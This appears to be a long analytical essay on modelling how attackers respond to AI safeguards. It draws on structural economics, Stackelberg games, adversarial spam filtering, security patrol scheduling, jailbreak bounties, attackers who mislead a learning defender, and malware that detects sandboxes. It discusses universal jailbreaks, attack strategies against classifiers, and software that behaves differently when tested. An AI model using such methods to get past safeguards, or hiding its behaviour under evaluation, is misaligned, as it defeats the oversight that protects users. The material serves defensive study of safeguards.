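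Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people a year start a plan that requires 100 requests to an AI assistant, and that 10% of those who finish it succeed. Without safeguards, they can make five requests a day, so the plan takes 20 days. If 30% of them persist that long, the expected number of successes is 10 × 30% × 10% = 0.3 a year. If safeguards add 40 days and only 3% persist for the full 60, the expected number falls to 0.03. Without the assistant, the plan takes 90 days, 1% persist, and the expected number is 0.01. The safeguards therefore cut the harm added by the assistant from 0.29 successes a year to 0.02.

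This is a structural model in Lucas's sense. The time people are willing to spend corresponds to V, and the company assumes that it stays the same when the safeguards change. Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and acknowledge that some are false, but they think a developer can make all of them conservative.

The weakest assumption seems to be that people make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. A novice whose request the assistant refuses can look up the answer in a textbook, ask another chatbot or change the plan. If 10 of the 100 requests account for 30 of the 40 extra days, someone who finds those answers elsewhere may need only a little over 30 days instead of 60. The measured E(r) then overstates the protection. Lucas warned about this kind of adjustment, and the model leaves it out even though it is meant to allow for adjustment.

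The same assumption can lead to the absurd result that releasing the assistant makes the world safer than not releasing it. If safeguards added 100 days in the example, the plan would take 120 days with the assistant and 90 without it, but the equation would still be based on people continuing with the assistant. The developer can prevent this by assuming that attackers use whichever method is faster.

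The model also fixes the number of attempts per year. This overestimates risk if safeguards discourage people from starting, but underestimates it if somebody publishes a working jailbreak and more people try. The paper simulates a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With its example settings, risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, which would leave time for a company that responds within one month. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts. In the invented example, a jailbreak that removed almost all of the delay would return the expected number of successes to nearly 0.3 a year. If it also doubled the number of people who start, the figure would be nearly 0.6, and risk would exceed the acceptable level sooner.

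The model also treats attempts as independent. This doesn't affect expected harm if people merely happen to succeed at the same time, because the expected harms of separate attempts can be added whether or not the attempts are linked. It is a problem if people share methods, because one person's 40 days of work can then save everyone else 40 days. The company tries to allow for sharing by continuing to test after release. Its testers search the internet for new jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets, and the company updates E(r) with what they find.

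Clymer and colleagues call their approach a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they say it is hard to apply where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. They also warn that combining cautious assumptions could burden companies with false alarms. The model still improves on an attack success rate alone, because readers who doubt an assumption can change it and see how the result changes. But the company is hypothetical, so there is no real outcome to compare with the forecast.

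### How well structural forecasts have done

The best-known test of a structural forecast comes from a Mexican programme called PROGRESA, which paid poor families to send their children to school. From 1997 to 1999 the programme ran an experiment in 506 villages, randomly assigning 320 to receive payments and 186 to serve as a comparison. The economists Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin used data from families that had not received payments to model how families choose between school and work for their children. They then predicted school attendance in the villages that received payments.

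They could do this because children's wages already differed. A family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could have earned, so its response to wages is some evidence of how it would respond to a payment. An attacker model that predicted a new safeguard's effect from people's responses to a small extra cost would rely on the same reasoning.

*Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (Chen, 2018) reports the results. The table gives 1998 attendance for four of the eight groups of children.

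| Children | No payments | With payments | Todd and Wolpin's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | 66.5% | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| Boys aged 12–15 | 72.5% | 76.3% | 77.1% |
| Girls aged 13–15, behind, primary school completed | 44.4% | 51.5% | 58.7% |
| Boys aged 13–15, behind, primary school completed | 57.1% | 58.3% | 66.7% |

Across the eight groups, the predictions were wrong by 2.8 percentage points on average. Assuming that payments would not affect attendance, and using the rates from villages without them, would have given an average error of 5.1 points. The model roughly halved that error, which is impressive for a policy these families had never experienced. It did worst for older children who had fallen behind, where its predictions were 7 to 8 points too high. Those groups had only 66 girls and 96 boys, so chance could explain much of that error.

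Chen then trained five machine-learning models on the same kind of data, without describing how families make decisions. Their average errors were between 2.2 and 2.5 points, all smaller than the structural model's. Chen concludes that the Lucas critique has little force in this case.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. One of the successful models, a simple decision tree, didn't use household income and, by Chen's own account, could not reflect any effect of the payments. Its average error was still smaller than Todd and Wolpin's, so it must have got close for some other reason. Average error across a few groups is therefore a weak test of whether a model captures how people respond to a policy. The structural model did better when Chen simulated families' decisions over many years. Its errors stayed around 10 points, while some of the machine-learning models were off by as much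 as 30.

Structural models can also be unstable when policy changes, as Estrella and Fuhrer found for some models with explicit expectations. A likely explanation is that a parameter stays the same only if the rest of the model is right. If the model omits a factor, the parameter estimates include part of that factor's effect and shift when the effect changes. This could easily happen with V. Suppose a company treats V as the money an attacker hopes to make, but some attackers mainly want to be the first to break a famous safeguard. Breaking a stronger safeguard brings more prestige, so for them V rises with the difficulty of the attack. The model would predict that these attackers will quit when they are more eager to continue.

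*DSGE as a Structured World Model* tests the value of structure in simulated economies. DSGE models, which many central banks use, derive an economy's path from the decisions of households and firms. Neural networks trained on a simulated economy's ordinary history predicted it well under familiar conditions, with errors of at most 0.08 standard deviations. After extreme shocks, the most flexible networks had errors of 3 to 4 standard deviations. Training the same kinds of network on simulated data that included rare conditions and other policies cut errors after extreme shocks by about half. It also cut errors under new policies by a factor of 10 to 280 when those policies moved the economy into unfamiliar conditions.

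An AI company could use the same method by training a forecasting system on simulated attackers who face many different safeguards. But in the benchmark, the structural model also generated the correct answers. The results therefore show how much a correct model of behaviour can help, but they don't test whether economists have such a model of a real economy. Nobody knows the true rules that attackers follow, so a system trained on simulated attackers would also learn the simulation's mistakes.

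A company can test its own model the way Todd and Wolpin tested theirs. Before it releases a stricter classifier, it can fit the model to data from the old classifier and record how many successful attacks it expects. It should also record a forecast that assumes attackers won't respond. If the structural model's forecast is no closer to the outcome than that one, the company has little reason to trust the model for a larger change.

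## Game models of attackers and defenders

A structural model predicts how attackers will respond to a safeguard that a company has already designed. In a game model, the company uses the same kind of prediction to choose the safeguard. It works out the attackers' best response to each option, then picks the option that leaves the least harm after that response.

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and responds. This order fits safeguards fairly well, because a company has to release a classifier before attackers can probe it.

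Let x be the defender's strategy, a an attack, and L(x, a) the expected harm. If a*(x) is the attackers' best response to x, the defender's value is

value = the minimum over x of L(x, a*(x))

A strategy that achieves this minimum, together with the attackers' response to it, is a Stackelberg equilibrium. To calculate a*(x), the defender has to know what attackers want. A defender who doesn't know can minimize the worst case instead:

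guarantee = the minimum over x of the maximum over a of L(x, a)

Harm can't exceed this amount whatever the attackers want, as long as the model includes every attack they can make and the estimates of harm are right. If attackers only want to do as much harm as possible, the two quantities are equal.

### Two channels and one reviewer

Suppose attacks reach a system through two channels, A and B, and the defender can review only one of them at a time. A review always stops the attack. An unreviewed attack does harm of 6 in A and 2 in B. In the past, 90% of attacks came through B, so always reviewing B looks like a good choice:

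0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.6 per attack

Once attackers notice, they switch to A, and each attack does 6 units of harm, ten times the forecast. Always reviewing A would be safer, because attackers could then do only 2 units of harm per attack in B.

The defender can do better still by choosing at random. If p is the share of the time spent reviewing A, the expected harm of an attack is

through A: 6 × (1 − p)

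through B: 2 × p

At p = 75%, the harm through each channel is 1.5. A lower p would increase the harm through A and a higher p would increase the harm through B, so 1.5 is the lowest harm the defender can guarantee. This forecast also holds if the mix of attacks changes, because the harm is the same whichever channel attackers choose. In exchange, the defender gives up the 0.6 that reviewing B would have achieved if attackers had not switched channels.

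Attackers may know the 75%, but they must not see which channel the defender is reviewing. If they could, they would always use the other one, and the average harm would be 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. The guarantee also applies to each attempt, not each goal. Someone who can retry through A without penalty has a 94% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. Random checks therefore work best when a failed attempt has serious consequences, such as prison for a bomber, and much less well against a jailbreaker who can open another free account.

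A defender who knows what attackers want can reduce the harm per attack below 1.5. Suppose attackers earn 1 from a successful attack through A and 3 from one through B. They prefer B whenever 3p is greater than 1 − p, so reviewing A 26% of the time is enough to keep them in B, the less harmful channel. The next table gives the harm per attack for three strategies, including the case where a successful attack through B actually earns only 2.5.

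| Time spent reviewing A | Attackers earn 3 in B | Attackers earn 2.5 in B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.52 | 4.44 | 4.44 |
| 35% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 3.90 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The 26% strategy is the best of the three if the estimate is exactly right, but a modest error makes its losses more than eight times as large, because all the attackers switch channels at once. Reviewing A 35% of the time leads to slightly larger losses when the estimate is right, but it tolerates an error of that size. A company that relies on estimates of attackers' aims should leave a similar margin.

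### Spam filters that expect a response

Much of the early technical work was about email spam, because spammers change their messages whenever filters improve. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled a game between a spammer and a naive Bayes filter. This common type of filter scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if the total is too high.

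In the model, the spammer pays for each change to a message and gains a fixed amount if the message gets through. The spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that gets it past the filter, and makes them if they cost less than the gain. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that runs this reasoning in reverse. To judge a message x′, it calculates

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam)

where the sum runs over every original message x that the spammer would have sent out as x′. A harmless-looking message becomes suspicious if a disguised piece of spam would look just like it.

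The experiment compared an ordinary spam filter with a new one on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 pieces of spam. A simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each spam message. At one setting, the ordinary filter missed 94 pieces of spam before the attack and all 481 after it. The new filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

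The new filter seems to have recovered almost completely from the word-adding attack, but only against a spammer who was still attacking the old filter. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer didn't know the filter had changed, so we can't tell from the 93 misses how the new filter would do against someone who had studied it.

They also let spammers and the filter keep responding to each other, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels without settling. Spammers added words typical of legitimate mail, so the next filter learned to associate those words with spam. Spammers then dropped them, the words became typical of legitimate mail again, and the cycle restarted. There were generally far too many possible strategies to compute an equilibrium directly.

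This model also assumes that both players know everything about each other's costs and methods. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that attackers know the classifier perfectly. They showed how an attacker could efficiently learn enough about a classifier from one simple family to evade it.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, let the sender respond to the new filter itself. The filter designer chooses a set of weights w. The sender sees them and changes each message to lower its score, subject to a penalty that grows with the square of the change. The designer must anticipate this response when choosing w, which means solving one optimization problem inside another. Even the simplest problems of this kind are NP-hard, so no known method solves all of them quickly.

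Their main theorem makes the problem manageable in a special case. If the sender's losses are smooth and convex, and senders can change a message's features freely, the best response to w is

new message = old message + τ × w

where each message has its own number τ, which a single equation determines. All messages therefore move along the same line, and the designer can put this response directly into the original problem. Standard software can then find a good solution, though not always the best one.

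Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 messages from the oldest part of each of four email collections and tested them on later mail, divided into 80 periods in total. Their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than a standard classifier in 69 periods and worse in 6. It also did better in 48 periods and worse in 9 than a version that assumed senders wanted to damage the filter as much as possible, so the worst-case assumption was too pessimistic here. Compared with a model in which both sides move at the same time, it did better in only 16 periods and worse in 14. The game models had a smaller advantage with more training mail, and they took much longer to train.

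This test uses real mail from a later period, which makes it better than a test on simulated attacks. But the spammers who wrote that mail were responding to the filters in use at the time and had never faced this one. The results are therefore good evidence that the filter copes with how spam changes over the years, but weaker evidence about how spammers would respond if a large email provider adopted it.

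### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) extended the problem to anyone who changes their behaviour to get a better decision. In one example, a school wants promising students and knows that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school bases admission on the number of books in the home, parents can buy books that nobody will read.

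They call the players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f, and Contestant, who starts with features x, may pay to change them before Jury applies the rule. Jury wants to maximize

the share of people for whom f(best response to f) = the correct decision

Suppose, with invented figures, that the school wants families with at least 50 books, and that a place is worth the price of 19 more books to each family. If the school sets the threshold at 50, families with 31 to 49 will buy enough to get in too. If it sets the threshold at 69, exactly the families that already have 50 or more will get in, because the others would have to buy more than 19.

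Hardt and colleagues' main result covers "separable" costs like these, which depend only on a value for where someone starts and a value for where they end up. For such costs, they give an efficient method for finding a rule whose accuracy is close to the best possible. The rule is a raised threshold, as in the school example. For costs in general, getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, even for a designer who knows the correct decision for everyone. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise describes finding the best overall rule as computationally intractable.

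The raised threshold also puts a burden on qualified people that accuracy doesn't measure. A family with 50 books is already qualified, but now has to buy 19 more to be accepted. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) discusses this burden and studies rules that accept someone with a certain probability instead of always or never. A strict safeguard puts a similar burden on a security engineer who has to prove a legitimate purpose before a model will help.

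Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian website. Half of the reviews were spam. They roughly guessed how hard it would be for spammers to change each of 15 features, then simulated spammers for whom the difficulty was somewhat different, to see whether wrong guesses would ruin the result. The new classifier still beat a standard one, even when the simulated spammers changed their reviews only a little. However, no real spammers responded to it. The Kenyan phone experiment in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* went further by measuring how hard it was for people to change their behavior and then letting them respond.

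Contestant also knows the published rule exactly, whereas a jailbreaker has to work out what a classifier blocks. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies the case where people estimate an unpublished rule from examples of its decisions.

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) measures a defender's performance in a way that is useful for reading attack logs. Its measure, "Stackelberg regret", is the defender's actual losses minus the losses under the best fixed rule, allowing for how people would have responded to that rule. Suppose a defender always reviewed channel B, and every attack came through A and did 6 units of harm. If the best fixed rule would have reduced the harm to 1.5 per attack, the regret is 4.5. Replaying the log with A always reviewed would reduce the harm to 0 and give a regret of 6, but this is wrong because attackers who want to do the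 most harm would have switched to B.

### Airports, harbours and wildlife parks

Security agencies have used Stackelberg games to schedule real patrols. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have done so since August 2007 with a program called ARMOR, which randomizes checkpoints on the roads into the airport and patrols by dog teams in the terminals. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, explain that the police can override its schedules. ARMOR allows for several types of attacker and chooses the random schedule x that maximizes

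Σ (probability of attacker type t) × (police payoff when type t responds best to x)

Experts on airport security supplied the game model's payoffs. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, reviewed the evidence that ARMOR works. According to the game model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protect the airport better than six that choose terminals uniformly at random, but this comparison assumes that attackers behave as the model predicts.

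Arbitrary changes to the model's payoffs can change the schedule completely, but Taylor and colleagues found some reassurance in two checks. When they quadrupled the police's loss from a successful attack, the schedules stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and nearly the same with two. They also tested the software's assumption that attackers who find several targets equally good pick the one that is best for the police. This sounds optimistic, but assuming that they pick the worst one made little difference.

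Other evidence came from outside the model. In a laboratory game played for money, people playing the attacker did worse against ARMOR's schedules than against uniformly random ones. At the airport, seven stops in January 2009 turned up firearms, but there are no comparable figures from before ARMOR, and someone carrying a gun may not be planning an attack. The airport had also increased its security budget and begun to run several checkpoints at once, so a before-and-after comparison would not isolate the effect of the schedule.

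Taylor and colleagues consider deterrence generally impossible to measure directly, because nobody can count the attacks that people decided against. They also treat ARMOR as successful if it leads an attacker to choose a different target, since its job is to protect one particular airport. By that standard, a chatbot company's safeguards would succeed if they led attackers to use a competitor's chatbot instead.

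The US Coast Guard has scheduled patrols in Boston harbour with a similar program since April 2011. The program, described in *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012), uses a "quantal response" model, in which attackers are more likely to choose better targets but don't always choose the best one. Earlier programs assumed that attackers always choose the best target, but experiments show that people often don't. The logit model of attackers who stay, move or quit uses the same idea as quantal response.

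In the two-channel example, reviewing A 26% of the time left attackers with an expected gain of 0.74 in A and 0.78 in B. A perfectly rational attacker always chooses B, but real people would hardly notice the difference. In a logit model with a small amount of unpredictability (s = 0.5), 48% of attackers choose A, and the harm per attack rises from 0.52 to about 2.4. The best strategy against these attackers is to review A, the more dangerous channel, about 53% of the time, twice as often as against perfectly rational attackers. This lowers the harm per attack to about 1.23.

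In simulations, An and colleagues found that the quantal response model handled real-world uncertainty better than a model of perfectly rational attackers. They compared PROTECT's schedules with those that people had made, and a team of mock attackers assessed the patrols before and after the Coast Guard began using PROTECT. The Coast Guard called the Boston deployment a success. As in Los Angeles, outside experts estimated how much each target was worth. PROTECT also assumes that attackers gain whatever the Coast Guard loses. Earlier programs did not assume this, because attackers might welcome the publicity from even a failed attack.

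Poaching happens far more often than terrorism, so forecasts of it are easier to test. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes PAWS, a system that predicts where poachers will set snares and plans patrols with a game model. This model, too, allows for poachers who don't act perfectly rationally. The records are hard to learn from because rangers find snares only where they patrol, and even there they miss many well-hidden ones.

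In the first field test, rangers in a Ugandan park spent a month in two areas they had rarely patrolled but the model rated as high-risk. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that they found three sets of snares, more than in 91% of earlier months. Xu and colleagues call the result inconclusive because there was no control group. They found the next test, an eight-month comparison of areas with high and low predicted risk, more convincing. They then tested areas of high, medium and low risk in two more parks, one in Uganda and one in Cambodia. Rangers found poaching activity in 38 map squares of the Ugandan park and removed more than 1,000 snares from the Cambodian park in a single month.

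Comparing areas by predicted risk is a good test of whether a model can identify where poachers are, but not of whether they respond to new patrols as the game predicts or set fewer snares overall. A company could likewise find more misuse in the accounts its model flags than in other accounts without learning whether flagging reduces misuse.

### Games between attackers and language models

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models jailbreaking as a conversation in which the defender accepts, rejects or redirects each prompt and the attacker then chooses the next one. If a jailbreak occurs, the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets −1. Otherwise both get 0.

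These payoffs make the full game easy to solve. A defender who refuses every request always gets 0, the highest possible payoff, so this is an equilibrium strategy. No company would want that equilibrium, and it arises only because the payoffs don't penalize the defender for refusing harmless requests.

Han and Zhu don't propose refusing everything. They say that computing the best strategy for the whole game is intractable because the number of possible prompts is unlimited, and they look for a local equilibrium instead. Their defender, called the Purple Agent, simulates prompts that an attacker might try next. It remembers those that would produce a jailbreak, as well as those that have already done so, and blocks new prompts that are close to them in meaning. The conversation is in local equilibrium when the current prompt fails and

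average success of nearby prompts ≤ ε

for some small number ε. This is a weaker condition than it sounds, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one prompt that works.

Han and Zhu tested the Purple Agent on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, with an automated attacker that had 200 rounds. The stronger version of this attacker averaged 79.0 jailbreaks without the Purple Agent and 39.4 with it. On three other models, with 100 rounds, the Purple Agent reduced jailbreaks by between about a fifth and about two fifths. This is useful protection against each attempt, but it does little to stop an attacker who can make many attempts. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that ordinary users would notice little, but they report no test on harmless requests.

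Developers can also train an attacker model and a defender model against each other, a method called self-play. Training rewards the attacker for writing attacks that succeed and the defender for resisting them while still helping with harmless requests. Because the defender keeps facing new attacks, self-play should prepare it better than training on a fixed list of old jailbreaks.

Self-play may cycle, however. In the two-channel game, if each side responds only to the other's latest move, the defender reviews B, attackers move to A, the defender follows, and attackers go back to B. Dalvi's spam filter got stuck in the same way. If each side instead responds to the average of all the other's past moves, the share of time the defender spends on A approaches the ideal 75%. The mathematician Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this works for every game in which one side's loss is the other's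 gain and both have finitely many moves. Her result suggests keeping earlier attackers in the training so that the defender can still resist them. But it assumes that each side always finds its best response, which no one can ensure when the moves are all the prompts a person could write.

When an attacker model can no longer beat the defender it trains against, the two may be close to an equilibrium, or the attacker may just have stopped improving. Testers can check by freezing the defender and training a new attacker against it. If the new attacker does much better than the old one, the original pair had not reached an equilibrium. Gray Swan found with Claude Opus 5 that a better-trained attacker can make a large difference.

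### Moves missing from the model

An equilibrium strategy's guarantee holds only against the attacks included in the model. Suppose the system in the two-channel example has a third channel, C, which the defender has overlooked and where an attack does harm of 4. The defender correctly solves the two-channel game, reviews A 75% of the time and B 25%, and expects harm of at most 1.5. But attackers who find C do harm of 4 every time, because C is never reviewed. If the defender had known about C, the best strategy would have been to review A 60% of the time, C 40% and B never, which would have kept expected harm to at most 2.4.

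Errors in the estimated harm matter less than errors about attackers' aims. If a successful attack through A does harm of 9 instead of the estimated 6, the expected harm under the 75% strategy rises only from 1.5 to 2.25, because three quarters of attacks through A still fail. A worst-case strategy performs gradually worse as the harm estimates become less accurate, while a strategy tuned to attackers' aims can fail suddenly, as the 26% strategy did. This is a good argument for using worst-case strategies for AI safeguards, since companies know more about what an attack would damage than about what attackers want. Attackers may also mislead a company that tries to learn their aims from their behaviour.

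The worst case can also be too pessimistic to help in choosing a safeguard. If the list of moves includes every possible prompt, the guaranteed limit on harm for most current models is close to the harm they would do with no safeguard. Brückner and Scheffer's filters did better when they were designed for senders who had aims of their own and faced a penalty for each change. A company can get some of the same benefit by modeling attackers with a realistic budget and the option of giving up, which Taylor and colleagues call staying home.

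Adaptive testing can supply moves that the designers didn't think of. When testers find a new way in, the company can add it to the game and solve it again, as the defender would after discovering channel C. If the guarantee has barely changed after several rounds of added moves, the model probably includes most of the attacks that matter to those testers. If each round still makes the guarantee noticeably worse, the company should expect real attackers to find more.

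## When attackers respond to the test itself

A company can add a newly discovered attack to its game model only if the person who found it reports it, and that person may have reasons not to. Criminals and developers react to a company's published test results. Attackers may also act deceptively if they know a company is learning from their behaviour, and some software behaves differently when it detects a test. All of this can make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

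### Publishing a test or keeping it secret

When testers publish their attacks, criminals can see which techniques the test covered and try others. Developers can also train their models on the published attacks, and may do so by accident because language models learn from much of the internet. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most useful benchmarks are likely to leave the most traces in public data.

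Secrecy helps with both problems, and hidden rules worked better than visible ones in the Kenyan phone experiment. But by Kerckhoffs's principle, a safeguard shouldn't depend on secrecy.

Outsiders also can't check a secret test. Chouldechova and colleagues could challenge one study's choice of "harmful" requests only because they could read the requests.

Even if nobody leaks a secret test, it becomes less reliable when a developer reuses it to choose between versions of a safeguard. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a classifier on the same 200 secret attacks and releases the version with the lowest attack success rate per attempt. If all 20 versions really let through 10% of such attacks, and their random errors are independent, the chosen version will score about 6% on average, because the developer has picked the one that happened to do well on those 200 attacks. On a fresh set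 of attacks, it would score about 10%.

Some information helps honest readers more than attackers. For example, Anthropic has published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block, such as all requests to develop ransomware, and what they should allow, such as ordinary debugging. Attackers could learn much of this from a few refusals, but researchers need the list to tell a jailbreak from an answer the company meant to allow. A list of prompts that get past the classifiers would be far more useful to attackers.

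In software security, researchers often report a flaw privately and publish it after the company has fixed it. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more from responsible disclosure than attackers do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the same approach should often work for jailbreaks, since companies can usually fix one once they know about it. But one company's fix doesn't protect other models. If the technique works on those too, publishing it after the first fix could still do harm.

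### Paying testers to report what they find

Someone who finds a way past a safeguard before its release can report it, sell it, or keep it secret until launch, when it may be worth more. If they keep it secret, they look to the company like a tester who found nothing.

Let R be the reward for reporting now and K what the bypass will be worth at launch to someone who uses it, sells it or becomes famous for it. Let r be the chance that somebody else reports it first, which would make it worthless. A tester who cares only about money will report now if

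R > (1 − r) × K

If R is $35,000 and K is $50,000, the tester will report only if r is above 30%. A company can therefore get more reports by paying more or by having more capable people search for the same flaws.

The computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed using this competition to measure security. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. To estimate this cost, a company offers a small reward and raises it until someone reports a flaw. Suppose one tester can find a flaw for $2,000 and the next best tester would need $5,000. The first tester would like to wait for a larger reward, but waiting much past $5,000 is risky because the second tester then has a reason to find the flaw too.

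The company fixes the flaw and starts again. Schechter argues that once the company has fixed every reported flaw and nobody claims the reward any more, the cost to break is at least as high as the reward. This requires the company to pay for every distinct flaw, not just the first.

Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, treats the scheme as an auction and finds several weaknesses. The company may never hear about a flaw that is worth more to its finder than the reward. Someone who sells access to a bypass can earn money repeatedly. For example, Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. A single reward would have to compete with everything such a tool might earn before the developer blocks it.

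A tester can also report a flaw, collect the reward and sell the flaw to criminals before the company fixes it. Ozment suggests withholding part of the reward if anyone exploits the flaw before the fix. This discourages a sale only if the company withholds more than a buyer would pay. Testers might also agree to wait for a larger reward, though this is harder if they don't know how many others are searching.

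Competition makes people report sooner, but it also makes them less willing to start searching, because most will earn nothing for their work. Ozment therefore recommends high rewards at the beginning, since testers can look for further flaws with less effort once they have learned how a product works.

Current AI bounties meet only some of these conditions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) originally offered $25,000, which OpenAI (2026) doubled to $50,000 in July 2026. The original reward was only for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all five test questions. Someone who found a different one later had no promise of payment, and so had less reason to report it.

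These rewards are smaller than the largest ones for ordinary security flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding. Attackers can also earn money through public contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a total of $300,000 in prizes for attacks on models from leading companies.

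Both companies' biology bounties accept only approved applicants and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. These restrictions are sensible for questions about biological weapons, but they leave fewer rivals who might report the same jailbreak first, so a tester risks less by waiting to report it. They also exclude some of the people most likely to sell a jailbreak, so the companies can't use the bounty to learn what those people know. Anthropic's agreement forbids testers to publish a jailbreak without permission even after the company fixes it, which is a drawback for a researcher who wants credit for the work.

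Anthropic also decides how much to pay. A tester who expects $10,000 on average should use that figure for R, not the advertised maximum of $35,000. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. An unclaimed $50,000 reward is therefore some evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, but it doesn't show that finding one would cost at least $50,000.

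### Attackers who mislead a learning defender

Companies can also learn about attackers by changing a safeguard and watching how they respond. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when an attacker knows the company is doing this and responds dishonestly.

Their model is a Stackelberg game in which a defender has fewer guards than targets and chooses how often to guard each one. The attacker observes these probabilities and picks the target with the highest expected gain:

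gain from target i = (1 − c(i)) × r(i) + c(i) × p(i)

Here c(i) is the chance that target i has a guard, r(i) is what the attacker gets from a successful attack, and p(i) is what the attacker gets from a failed one. The defender doesn't know r and p, so it tries different guard probabilities and infers the payoffs from the attacker's choices. A dishonest attacker invents payoffs and consistently acts as if they were true.

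In their example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a success at A and 1 from a success at B, and neither side gains or loses from a failed attack. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A 75% of the time, which makes the two targets equally attractive to the attacker. In the model, the attacker then picks the target that is better for the defender, which is A. But if the attacker pretends that A is worth only 1, the defender divides the guard's time equally between the targets.

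| | Honest attacker | Dishonest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent guarding A | 75% | 50% |
| Attacker's expected gain | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Defender's expected loss | 0.25 | 0.50 |

By pretending to value the targets equally, the attacker doubles both their own gain and the defender's loss. The defender can't detect the pretence, because an attacker who really valued the targets equally would act the same way.

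Dividing the guard's time equally is also the defender's worst-case strategy, the one it would use if it knew nothing about the attacker. Gan and colleagues prove that, in their model, an attacker can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to its worst-case strategy. The defender then learns nothing useful, although it is no worse off than if it had chosen that strategy from the start. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that in Stackelberg games more generally, the follower can always compute optimal or near-optimal false payoffs.

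The proposed remedy is that the defender commits in advance to a rule for using what it learns. For example, it might announce that if the attacker seems to value both targets equally, it will guard A 50% of the time and B 49%. To keep seeming to value them equally, the attacker now has to attack B, for an expected gain of 0.51. It would gain 0.75 by being honest, so it no longer benefits from this particular lie. But an attacker who pretended that A was worth 1.02 would not trigger the rule and would still gain nearly 1.5.

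The defender therefore needs one rule that works against every plausible lie. If the defender has a complete list of possible attacker types, Gan and colleagues' method can efficiently find the best such rule. This is the rule that, in the worst case on the list, preserves the largest share of what the defender would have achieved against an honest attacker. Under this rule, attackers do best by being honest. For defenders without such a list, Gan and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to which of the equally attractive targets the defender steers the attacker towards, so that the result of a lie is harder to predict.

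They tested these ideas in simulated games. When the attacker types were random, ignoring dishonesty reduced the defender's payoff only slightly. The loss was much larger when the list of types included an attacker who gains exactly what the defender loses, because the other types could then gain by imitating that attacker. In those games, the best rule sometimes recovered nearly all of the loss, and the randomized rules usually did less well but still helped.

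The result is most relevant to organised attackers. The model has a single attacker who keeps up the pretence indefinitely, and it leaves out what the attacker loses by pretending while the defender is learning. Thousands of unconnected jailbreakers could hardly coordinate, and most would rather use a good technique today than mislead a company for someone else's benefit. A state agency might have the patience to send a chatbot many clumsy requests about one subject, so that the company concentrates its safeguards there, while saving its best technique for another. A company can limit this risk by refusing to relax a safeguard just because its logs show few attacks.

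### Software that recognises a test

Computer security researchers have long studied programs that hide malicious behavior during testing. To find out whether a program is malicious, analysts run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't do damage outside. Malware authors responded by adding checks for signs of a sandbox. If the malware finds any, it may crash, wait or imitate a harmless program, saving its attack for a victim's computer. Malware authors keep looking for new signs as analysts hide the old ones.

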